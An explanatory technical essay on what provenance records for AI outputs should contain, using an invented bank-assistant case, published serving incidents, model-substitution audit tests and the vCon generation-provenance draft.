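# Provenance records for AI outputs: generation evidence and the limits of model-level metadata

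## How an AI output is produced and who may need to question it

A provenance record for an AI output describes where the output came from and how it was made. The output may be a chat reply, a summary, a translation or a draft of a medical note. Most records name the model, the trained program that generated the text, and point to its developer's documentation. Fewer include details specific to that output, such as the text given to the model, the documents the surrounding software looked up, the settings used, or any changes someone made before the output reached its reader. Anyone who wants to audit, reproduce or contest an output will probably need some of these details.

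The concept of provenance predates generative AI. *PROV-Overview* (2013), which introduces a family of World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standards, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". Readers can use that information to judge whether the thing is reliable. The definition fits a chatbot's answer well enough, but it is very general. *LLMography* (2026), a paper on documenting conversations between people and AI systems, notes that general provenance models do not specify how to represent prompts, corrections, rejected suggestions or a person's final approval.

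### An invented case

In an invented example, a bank runs an assistant on its website, built on a language model that it rents from an outside developer. A customer asks whether she would pay a fee for repaying €20,000 of her loan early. The bank's software searches its documents and finds last year's tariff, under which early repayment was free, so the assistant tells her there is no fee. But the current tariff for her loan charges one per cent, and when she repays, the bank bills her €200.

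The text the model received listed no fee, and its answer matched that text, so the model did not malfunction in any obvious sense. Finding where the error entered requires following the request through the system.

### From question to answer

The application layer, which is the software around the model, combines the customer's question with other text before the model runs. All the text that the model receives for one run is called the context. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user does not normally see. Earlier turns of the conversation may follow, and then the question. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents* that ChatGPT is itself such an application, adding a fixed system prompt, safety filters and chat memory to an underlying model.

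Many systems also use retrieval, in which the application layer fetches documents and puts passages from them into the context. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) follows one request through an assistant at an Indian insurer, where a claims officer asks whether a policy covers water damage from a burst water heater. The software converts her question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches for passages with similar numbers. It should also leave out files she has no permission to see, but it does this only if someone builds in that check. Then it ranks the remaining passages. Each step can lose the passage that matters. For example, the ranking favours well-written documents in widely used languages, so a circular in English may displace one in Telugu.

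The bank's error belongs to this stage. Darapaneni and colleagues include among their retrieval measures the lag between a change in a source document and the corresponding update to the search index. If the bank issued its new tariff on Monday but didn't rebuild the index until Friday, a customer who asked on Wednesday would get the old tariff.

Once the application layer has assembled the context, the model processes it as one continuous sequence. The system prompt, question and retrieved passages are all the same kind of input, with no separate channel for authority or validity. The model therefore processes an expired tariff like any other text, unless the wording includes a date and that date happens to affect the prediction. The context can also grow during a run. In Barolo's example, a user asks about today's weather in Vienna. The model generates a structured request for weather data,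 the application layer carries it out and appends the result, and the model continues from the longer context. The bank's assistant might fetch the customer's loan balance in the same way.

Next, software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model combines these arithmetically with its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the model's output is this whole set of probabilities. Choosing one token from the set is a separate operation with its own rules.

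Decoding settings control the choice of each word. The best known is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A low temperature favours the most likely words, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Other settings exclude unlikely words. Top-p, for example, keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9. The software then draws a word at random, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line cut into one piece per word, each as long as the word's probability.

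In an invented example, the bank's answer so far reads "Early repayment carries", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.70, "a" 0.20 and "an" 0.10. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.83. At temperature 1, "no" covers the range from 0 to 0.70 and "a" covers 0.70 to 0.90, so the software picks "a", and the sentence will probably go on to tell the customer about a fee. At temperature 0.5, the range for "no" extends to about 0.91, so the software picks "no" with the same draw.

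| Candidate word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| "a" | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| "an" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The seed is the number that fixes these draws, so software that starts from the same seed and uses the same drawing method makes the same draws. Aboulalaâ describes another common method, which adds separate random noise to every candidate's score and picks the highest total. Both methods give each word exactly the same chance, but the same seed may lead to different words. Some systems always take the most probable word, so the seed has no effect. Users cannot always see or set these options. Barolo notes that some models, including GPT-5, no longer accept a temperature and offer a "thinking effort" setting instead.

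The system adds the chosen token to the context and runs the calculation again, until the model generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. One early draw can therefore change everything after it. Small uncertainties also add up over many steps. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.7 at each of twenty steps, random draws would produce the full sequence of most likely tokens about once in 1,250 runs.

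In Aboulalaâ's account, high probability means that a continuation is typical of the language the model learned from, and no term in the training objective refers to the world. None of these probabilities measures truth, so the 0.70 for "no" does not mean there is a 70 per cent chance that the customer will pay nothing.

What the model generates may still differ from what the customer reads, because filters or people can block or rewrite a reply. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that drafts notes for doctors, who then accept, edit or overwrite them. A reply may also come from a cache, without a new model run. Darapaneni and colleagues describe caches that store a question with its answer and serve that answer to the next person who asks something similar. With such a cache,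 the bank could correct its index and still tell customers that repayment is free.

### Output, model and training data

Researchers use the word "provenance" for the origins of three things, including outputs and models. The origin of an output is the run just described. The origin of a model is its ancestry, since developers often make new models by further training an existing one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests for ancestry by giving models the beginnings of sentences whose next word is hard to predict. Easy sentences would be less useful because almost any model would complete, for example, a sentence about the first letter of the alphabet in the same way. An investigator who established a model's whole family tree with this method would still learn nothing about the tariff.

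Training data also have origins in the web pages, books and other texts from which the model learned. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026) distinguishes training data from the text a user submits. Of the two, only training data change the model's weights, which contain no links back to the texts that shaped them.

The bank's application layer could save the exact passage from last year's tariff because the tariff entered through the context. Suppose instead that the search had found nothing and the model had produced "no fee" from patterns in its weights. The customer would have read the same sentence. A record of the run could show that no tariff was in the context, but it could not identify which training document, if there was a single one, led to the answer.

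Model-level metadata is information that is the same for every output of a model, such as its name, version and model card (the developer's summary of intended uses and test results). Generation evidence is information captured about the run that produced one output, such as the context, decoding settings and seed. A provenance record that includes generation evidence is a generation record. *vCon Generation Provenance* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes a standard place for such information in vCon, a file format for stored conversations. The proposal is an individual draft that no standards group has endorsed. McCarthy-Howe's slides on it list the model, parameters, prompt, inputs and a hash of the output (a short fingerprint that changes if the output changes).

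### Three reasons to question an output

How much generation evidence is enough depends on who is asking, and why.

An auditor asks whether the system worked as it should, which requires both a standard to compare it with and a record of what it did. At the bank, the auditor would want to know how soon the index was supposed to be updated after a tariff change, when it last was, who approved that arrangement and how many other customers received the old figure. The record of one conversation contains almost none of this information. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a customer follows the guidance of a mortgage assistant named BankGPT and later learns that the product was unsuitable. Investigators in that case need the model version, prompt templates and decoding settings in use at the time, along with the approvals behind them and any emergency fixes.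 In many organisations, they write, these details are scattered across logs, configuration files and email threads.

The auditor also has to find which stage failed, because different people repair different stages. Darapaneni and colleagues propose checking whether the retrieved passages contained what the answer needed and whether the answer agreed with them. At the bank, the current tariff was missing from the retrieved passages, so the fault lies in retrieval and replacing the model would not fix it. Their rule identified the right cause for 91 per cent of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. Real cases will probably be harder, because another model usually has to estimate the scores for both checks and makes errors of its own.

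A replicator, typically a scientist or an engineer, asks whether the output can be obtained again. The usual method is replay, which means running the recorded inputs again. This requires the exact context, the same weights, the decoding settings and the seed, but not approvals. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) adds that when a model's output decides what happens next in an experiment, the record may also need the decision rule and the action that followed. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), on extracting findings from medical papers, recommends recording the version of the source document separately from the version of the model because the two change independently.

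At the bank, a replay from the saved context might well return "no fee" again. That would successfully reproduce the output, but the answer would still be false. If the replicator instead typed the question into the live assistant a month later, the updated index would probably supply the new tariff and the assistant would mention the one per cent charge. The mismatch would not cast doubt on the original record, because the context had changed. Replay also depends on access to the weights. As Barolo observes, researchers can re-run a model whose weights its developer has released. The bank rents its model, so it can replay the answer only while the developer keeps that version available.

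The customer wants to know whether the answer was wrong and who will put it right. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* includes the principles that people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge its output, and that its developers and operators should be accountable for its proper functioning. She needs the words the assistant showed her, the date, the tariff that applied to her loan and the name of someone who can refund €200, and she has little use for seeds or probabilities.

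Her question can also have a different answer from the auditor's. If the bank's policy allowed a week for updating the index and the update took four days, the auditor may find that the system worked as approved, even though the assistant misinformed her. She could show the error with a screenshot and the current tariff, without any record of how the model produced the sentence. If she kept no screenshot, she depends on the bank's logs to prove what the assistant told her.

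## Why the model's name and documentation do not identify what produced an output

The bank could attach the model's name and a link to its documentation to every answer its assistant gives. That documentation is useful for choosing and overseeing a model, but it wasn't designed to explain a single answer.

### Model documentation and version strings

Documentation of this kind began with data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and which uses they recommend. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an organisation should require a datasheet before admitting any training dataset to its registry. They would also use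 it to record how the compilers filled gaps in the data, so that later users don't have to work this out.

Mitchell and colleagues applied the same idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of their card: the model itself, its intended uses, conditions that may affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, detailed results, ethical concerns, and further warnings and advice. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that the section on the model itself covers the release date, version, type, licence and a contact, and that the original proposal included cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. A card helps a bank compare models before renting one and check whether the developer advises against its intended use, but it is less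 useful to the bank's customer. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

A system card covers more than the model, typically including the safeguards around it. Meta and OpenAI published documents under this name in 2022, and large developers now often release one with a major model, mainly to report safety tests. Even a thorough system card describes the system as tested, which may differ from the system that answered a customer months later.

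The version string is the identifier that software sends when it requests a model. Some version strings include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to indicate a fixed snapshot. Others are aliases, which a provider can redirect to a newer model. One checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can also have several identifiers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found examples in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, where separate identifiers covered a checkpoint's alias, its dated snapshot, a free tier and variants with different reasoning effort. Version strings are still worth logging because, if a developer announces a defect in one version, a company can use them to find every answer it requested from that version.

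### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on model-level metadata can be set out as follows.

1. An output depends on more than the model's weights.
2. Model-level metadata fix the weights at most.
3. Auditing, replaying or challenging an output usually requires whatever else varied.

If all three hold, a record that contains only model-level metadata is usually not enough for these purposes.

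An output is y = F(W, c, d, s, e), where W is the weights, c the context, d the decoding settings, s the seed, and e the software and hardware that run the model. Suppose the bank's assistant answers "no fee" on Wednesday and "one per cent" on Saturday, with the same W. The model card is identical for both answers, so it cannot explain the difference. The answers differ because the bank rebuilt its index on Friday, which changed c.

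The term e is easy to overlook. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate it, with five open models, five inference engines (the programs that run a model) and a reference implementation, all on self-hosted machines to keep the rest of the setup fixed. Changing the engine can change the output even when the weights and decoding settings stay the same.

The second premise includes the words "at most" because a name identifies the weights only if the provider actually runs that model under that name. The third premise applies only to questions about a particular output. A regulator who asks whether a developer tested its model in Telugu, for example, can check the model card without reading anyone's conversation.

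### Cases in which the name stayed the same

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers, though they were still requesting the models under the same names. The company traced the reports to three faults in its serving systems, which it explained the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

One fault, in routing, began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming, longer context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, which also offers Claude, the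 share peaked at 0.18 per cent. A log entry reading "Sonnet 4, 31 August" therefore does not show whether the fault affected that answer, but a record of which group of servers handled the request would.

In another fault, parts of the system ran at different numerical precision and could compute different most probable tokens. While correcting this, Anthropic exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. In the bank's example, where "no" had a probability of 0.70, the bug would leave only "a" and "an", with rescaled probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. The customer would then probably read about a fee whatever the seed. The bug's appearance depended on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had debugging tools on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Rerunning the prompt on repaired servers would probably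 not reproduce the bad answer.

The remaining fault, a server misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which slowed the diagnosis of all three faults.

A model's output can get worse even when its weights and serving systems are sound. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed new complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code (the company's programming assistant) and two related products.

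| Change in Claude Code | Period in 2026 | Models | Part of the run that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Settings |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Context |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Context |

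The API, which other companies' software uses to call the models, was unaffected. So in late March, a programmer using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and another calling it through the API could both truthfully record "Opus 4.6", although their requests differed in effort and perhaps in context.

The length limits show how small a relevant change can be. After weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to this prompt on each model and has built tools to make prompt changes easier to audit. Both reports are the company's own account of its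 failures, and outsiders lack the internal records to check them fully.

On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised stricter reviews and said it would publish its system prompts. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the company did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained access to the prompt.

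Publishing prompts helps, but it doesn't show which prompt was active during a particular run, and the prompt may not fully explain the output. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer called Musk and Donald Trump major sources of disinformation, as it had before, even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The outlet suspects further training or another hidden control. Different retrieved posts might also have caused the change, and outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without the contexts of those runs.

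### When the name is false or vague

Many customers buy access through gateways, businesses that resell several developers' models through one address. Unlike in the cases above, the model a gateway names may not be the one in use. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing a model, which sends all requests to a substitute, from diluting it, which sends only some. Either may result from misconfiguration, cost-cutting or deliberate misrepresentation.

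Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this problem. An auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares how often answers agree within each collection and between the two. The distance is

D = (agreement within the reference) + (agreement within the provider's answers) − 2 × (agreement between them).

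Suppose the trusted copy chooses "no", "a" and "an" with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, while the provider's model chooses them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.54, two from the provider's model with probability 0.38, and one from each with probability 0.43. The distance is 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.06. For identical models it would be zero, apart from sampling noise. For longer answers, the test counts matches position by position.

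In simulations with 25 prompts and ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (detection rate) of 77.4 per cent against alterations including watermarking and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, even though the test allowed for two common levels of precision. Some differed about as much as a different model would. An incorrectly implemented decoding setting can also trigger the test, so these results don't establish fraud.

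Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found the test easy to evade. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they simulated a provider that answered a fifth of requests with an 8-bit quantised version of a large Llama model. The test flagged this provider about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of original and quantised models were right about half the time, about the same as guessing. When asked what they were, models could often name their family, but fewer than 5 per cent of their answers about size or quantisation were correct, and a system prompt with a false name often overrode the true one.

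Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, obtained one answer to each prompt from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranked them by how unlikely their words were under the trusted model. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The test's power, averaged over every substitution rate from none to all, was about 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two models, between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards. In a check of live services, Gao's test flagged one endpoint in every trial, and Zhu and colleagues traced most of the difference to a missing space at the start of each answer.

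*AgentProv* (2026) shows that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests falsely indicate model substitution. It proposes comparing which tools a model calls in set situations, a method that distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in the evaluation.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only ordinary text but tries to allow for legitimate variation. The method scores how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts the whole batch for the temperature that fits it best, and counts the answers that remain unusual. On 26 ordinary endpoints serving the claimed model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a different model supplied 10 per cent of 200 answers, the method detected the substitution in at least 69 per cent of simulated audits in 13 of 16 settings. The tests by Gao and Zhu, given the same allowance for legitimate variation,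 detected no substitution in the settings where the paper compared them.

Even this method misses some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the detection rate on long answers never exceeded 7 per cent. In 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, the method also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. That endpoint may well be running the right model, so an alarm does not establish the cause of the difference it detects.

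Bruckner found that even one-word answers can distinguish models. When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, for example, Qwen3-Max always answered 42. Using ten such tasks in four languages, he could verify a model's identity with an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that false acceptances and false rejections each occurred at that rate. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers' versions of the same named model differed more than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models did. One product marketed as a company's proprietary model was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Bruckner stresses that such results may have innocent explanations.

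The problem also affects closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's outputs for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing its test would not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

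All these methods work on batches of answers. If the bank's supplier diverted 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, an auditor might detect the practice after 200 requests but still not know whether the customer's answer came from the substitute. To find out, the auditor would need the supplier's routing log or, with the supplier's cooperation, a check of the individual run such as Token-DiFR.

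### Quantised files and signed originals

The developer of an open model can digitally sign a hash of the weights so that anyone can check that their copy matches. But many people who run models on their own computers use a smaller, quantised file, often made by someone else, and the original signature doesn't cover that file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could recreate quantised model files exactly from the published information. They studied 198 of the most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for such files. None recorded enough about how the publisher had built the file to make this possible. The original weights and calibration data were at least potentially available for 148 of them, and 19 model cards named the release of the conversion program, but no card or file recorded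 the compiler, processor type and numerical settings used in the build.

They then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of detail. The model cards alone were enough to recreate only one file, and none of the four 4-bit files. Seven of the eight matched exactly on standard PC processors once two missing details were added: the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

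The same calculation can give different results depending on when the computer rounds. As a simplified example, suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.4 × 1.4 + 0.07. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 2.0 + 0.07, which rounds to 2.1. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 2.03, which rounds to 2.0. During quantisation, differences like this can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers stored in it.

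The practical effect may be negligible. In the one configuration where Liu and Tsai measured quality, changing the compiler setting altered a standard measure of prediction error by 0.06 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. A strict match is therefore a poor guide to quality. A mismatch still matters for security because an investigator cannot easily tell whether harmless rounding or tampering caused it. Statistical checks caught scattered alterations above a certain size but missed a targeted one.

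The person who makes the quantised file could sign it too. The signature would prove who published the file, but a dishonest publisher can sign an altered file. To link the file to the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, which requires the missing build details.

### Whether a finer identifier would be enough

A defender of model-level metadata could accept these cases and conclude that the identifiers were too coarse. Providers could use dated snapshots, and operators could compute a single hash of the whole configuration, including the weights, serving software, system prompt, default settings and search index.

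Some evidence suggests that dated snapshots can be stable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the next token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They deliberately set a high detection threshold, so they may have missed small changes. Their method also cannot tell whether a change came from the model or the serving software. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

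This kind of monitoring is becoming more widely applicable. Only 23 per cent of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them. The method looks for prompts on which tiny changes to a model visibly alter its output, and the paper tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. However, even a perfectly stable snapshot would not have prevented the shortened context and lower effort setting that affected Claude Code's users.

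A hash of the configuration would have changed with Grok's system prompt, the new effort default and the added length limits. But a hash shows only that something changed, so the operator must also keep the configuration itself. The hash must also cover the machine that handled the request, because during Anthropic's routing fault, a hash of the intended configuration would have been the same for correctly and wrongly routed requests.

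Some differences arise within a single configuration. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two programmers could run identical software, with identical hashes, and one would lose part of the context because her session had been idle that long. Random draws and live data also vary from run to run. The model's output probabilities vary slightly too, because providers process several users' requests together and the composition of the group can affect the arithmetic.

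The objection holds for simple systems. The smile detector from the original model-card proposal is a likely example. If it runs as a fixed program on one machine, without memory, retrieval or random choices, its exact version and the photograph are enough to reproduce the result. The same would be true of a small program that sorts the bank's incoming letters into complaints and other post, if it always picks the most probable label. The photograph or letter is itself generation evidence, but the person asking often already has a copy.

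The bank could bring its assistant closer to this position by archiving its search index after every update, hashing each version and keeping the customer's conversation. An investigator could then repeat Wednesday's search and would probably find the old tariff, but only if the search software returned the same passages the second time. Saving the tariff passage with the answer would take only a few hundred words of storage and would not depend on repeating the search.

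## What a record of one generation contains

The saved tariff passage would explain the bank's wrong answer, but answering other questions about the same run requires different details. A full generation record covers the model, all its input, how the software chose the words, what other programs did during the run, and what happened to the text afterwards.

### The fields one by one

The model field should identify the program that computed the answer. It needs the exact version and, where the operator can get them, the inference engine, the numerical precision and the group of servers that handled the request. Recording the requested model separately from the one that responded also helps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of logging rules from an open-source project, has a field for each, so a log can show that an application requested "gpt-4"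 but got its response from "gpt-4-0613". The provider usually supplies the name in the response, and a dishonest gateway could falsify it.

The rendered prompt is the context the model received after the application layer filled in its template. The bank's template might be an instruction to answer from the passages below, with gaps for the passages and the question. Storing only the template's name and version saves space, but two prompts from the same template can contain entirely different passages and questions. McCarthy-Howe therefore defines the prompt as the model's full input, including system instructions and retrieved text.

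A rendered prompt contains the words of each retrieved passage but often not their origin. The record should also include the document, its version and the passage's position in it, so that an auditor can check whether the source was current and read the surrounding text. Suppose the bank's software cuts documents into short pieces and separates "Early repayment is free" from "for loans signed before 2020". The first piece would be an accurate copy but would still mislead. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* recommends saving both the source passages and the way the software divided the document. Such details are easy to lose, and the same paper discloses that its authors used ChatGPT and Claude to help find and summarise literature but did not systematically record the model versions.

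The decoding settings and seed show how the software chose among candidate words. The record should also include default settings, because a provider can change them. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, a log of only the settings that programmers had chosen themselves would not have shown the change. A recorded seed does not guarantee that an output can be reproduced, since OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

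The record needs to include both the arguments and the results of each tool call. If the bank's assistant looked up the customer's balance, for example, the live system could return a smaller figure in a later replay. A list of the available tools is also useful. If the log shows no call to the bank's fee calculator, an auditor can check the list to see whether the model had access to the calculator. OpenTelemetry has a field for this list but advises against filling it by default because it can be large.

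The record should show which filters and access checks ran, which version of the rules each used, and the result. Readers cannot tell from the finished text whether an access check removed a document before the model ran or a filter rewrote a sentence.

The record should contain the output as well as its hash, because nobody can recover the text from the hash. The operator must also decide which version to hash. If a bank's software adds a disclaimer to every reply, the model's output and the message the customer receives have different hashes.

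The time of the run shows which tariff applied, and it should include the time zone because tariffs often change at midnight. For each human edit, the record needs to show who made it, when, and the text before and after. If a doctor replaces a correct dose in an AI-drafted note with a wrong one, a record with only the final note makes the mistake look like the model's.

Few people need all of this. The table sorts the fields by purpose for a system like the bank's.

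| Field | Audit | Replay | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and serving configuration | Needed | Needed | Rarely needed |
| Rendered prompt | Needed | Needed | Sometimes useful |
| Retrieved passages with document versions | Needed | Wording only | Useful |
| Decoding settings and seed | Settings only | Needed | Not needed |
| Tool calls and results | Needed | Needed | Needed if they affected the answer |
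| Filters and access checks | Needed | Only to recreate the final message | Sometimes useful |
| Output and its hash | Needed | Needed for comparison | Needed |
| Time | Needed | Only if the run used the date | Needed |
| Human edits | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

### The vCon draft as a worked format

A vCon file stores a conversation in named parts: the people and organisations involved, the dialogue, any attachments and any analysis, such as a summary. McCarthy-Howe's draft adds a provenance object to a machine-written turn or analysis. The object describes the single model call that produced that text. Software that doesn't recognise the object can ignore it and still read the conversation.

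Only the vendor, the model's name and the time of generation are mandatory. The draft recommends most of the other members, but a record without them still complies. An invented record for the bank's answer could look like this:

| Member | Status | Value in the bank's record |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Required | example-ai |
| Model name | Required | example-model-3 |
| Model version | Optional | example-model-3-2026-04-15 |
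| Time of generation | Required | 10 June 2026, 09:41 UTC |
| Parameters | Optional | Temperature 0.5, seed 1207 |
| Prompt | Optional | Full text, with a hash |
| Inputs | Optional | Customer's question; last year's tariff (attachment 0); a hash of each |
| Output hash | Optional | Hash of "Early repayment carries no fee." |
| Software | Optional | bank-assistant/4.2 |
| Registry | Optional | Empty (it can point to an outside service that holds evidence of the record) |

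With this record, an investigator could open the attachment, see that the tariff had expired and look for the fault in retrieval. If the bank had filled in only the required fields, the investigator would have only the vendor, the model and the time. A correct answer about branch opening hours, generated a minute later, would then have the same record except for the time.

The optional list of inputs can refer only to material in the same vCon file, so the bank has to attach the tariff to the file before listing it as an input. The draft also lets operators omit any setting left at the provider's default, so the record would not show a change to that default like the one in Claude Code. For privacy, an operator can store a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself.

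In JSON, the text format that vCon uses, `{"fee":0}` and `{"fee": 0}` mean the same thing, but the extra space gives them different hashes. McCarthy-Howe recommends converting JSON to a standard layout before hashing it. The bank's disclaimer poses a harder problem. The draft defines the output hash as covering the content of the turn, but it also defines hashes as covering the exact bytes that the model produced, and the two differ once software adds a disclaimer. If the bank hashed the model's words, a check against the message the customer received would fail, and the draft recommends treating such a failure as a sign that the content's integrity is broken.

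The provenance object has no dedicated field for the server group, the version of the search index, the result of a filter or a later human edit. It also does not cover a run with several model calls, such as the one for Barolo's weather question. A companion proposal covers whole sessions, including tool calls and their results.

McCarthy-Howe calls a provenance record "an assertion, not proof of origin", because the party that generated the content writes the record. He also warns that using the recorded seed and settings again may not reproduce the output.

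Version 00 of the draft, from June, expires on 6 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it. McCarthy-Howe presented it on 22 July to the vCon working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In the slides, McCarthy-Howe asked whether the required set was right, whether the output hash should be mandatory and whether the group wanted to adopt the draft. The minutes (IETF, 2026) list comments but no decision to adopt it. Jonathan Rosenberg said that prompts are often complex and can embed whole transcripts through templates, so the format needs a more flexible way to describe inputs. Jonathan Lennox pointed out that a human transcriber's work has provenance too and suggested not limiting the format to machines.

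### What other formats carry

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains Content Credentials, a format used mainly for images, audio, video and documents. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes a credential as a set of signed statements, with a hash that ties them to the file. The credential for a newly generated file records at least the time, the software and a code for AI-made content. Developers can add the prompt, seed, settings and any reference images, which C2PA calls a "generation recipe". One sample recipe gives a seed of 2847391052 and 50 processing steps.

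C2PA can record edits in more detail than the vCon draft. A credential can mark paragraphs 3 to 5 of a document as AI-written, or seconds 32.5 to 47 of a video as containing a replaced face, and the format has a separate code for human edits. Another optional field gives the level of human oversight. Code that Google publishes for the format lists three values for this field: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. From the last value, the bank's auditor would learn that someone had approved a text, but not who did so or what they checked.

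W3C's general-purpose PROV standards provide a way to record the links between entities, activities and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In PROV terms, the bank's run is an activity that used the old tariff and generated the answer, and the bank is a responsible agent. If the bank recorded every run this way, it could follow the links from the expired tariff to every answer produced with it. But PROV has no standard field for a temperature or a seed, so people in each field have to agree on their own additional terms. In astronomy, *IVOA Provenance Data Model* (Riebe, Servillat and colleagues, 2017) adopts W3C's definition of provenance and drafts a common way to describe, store and exchange the history of datasets.

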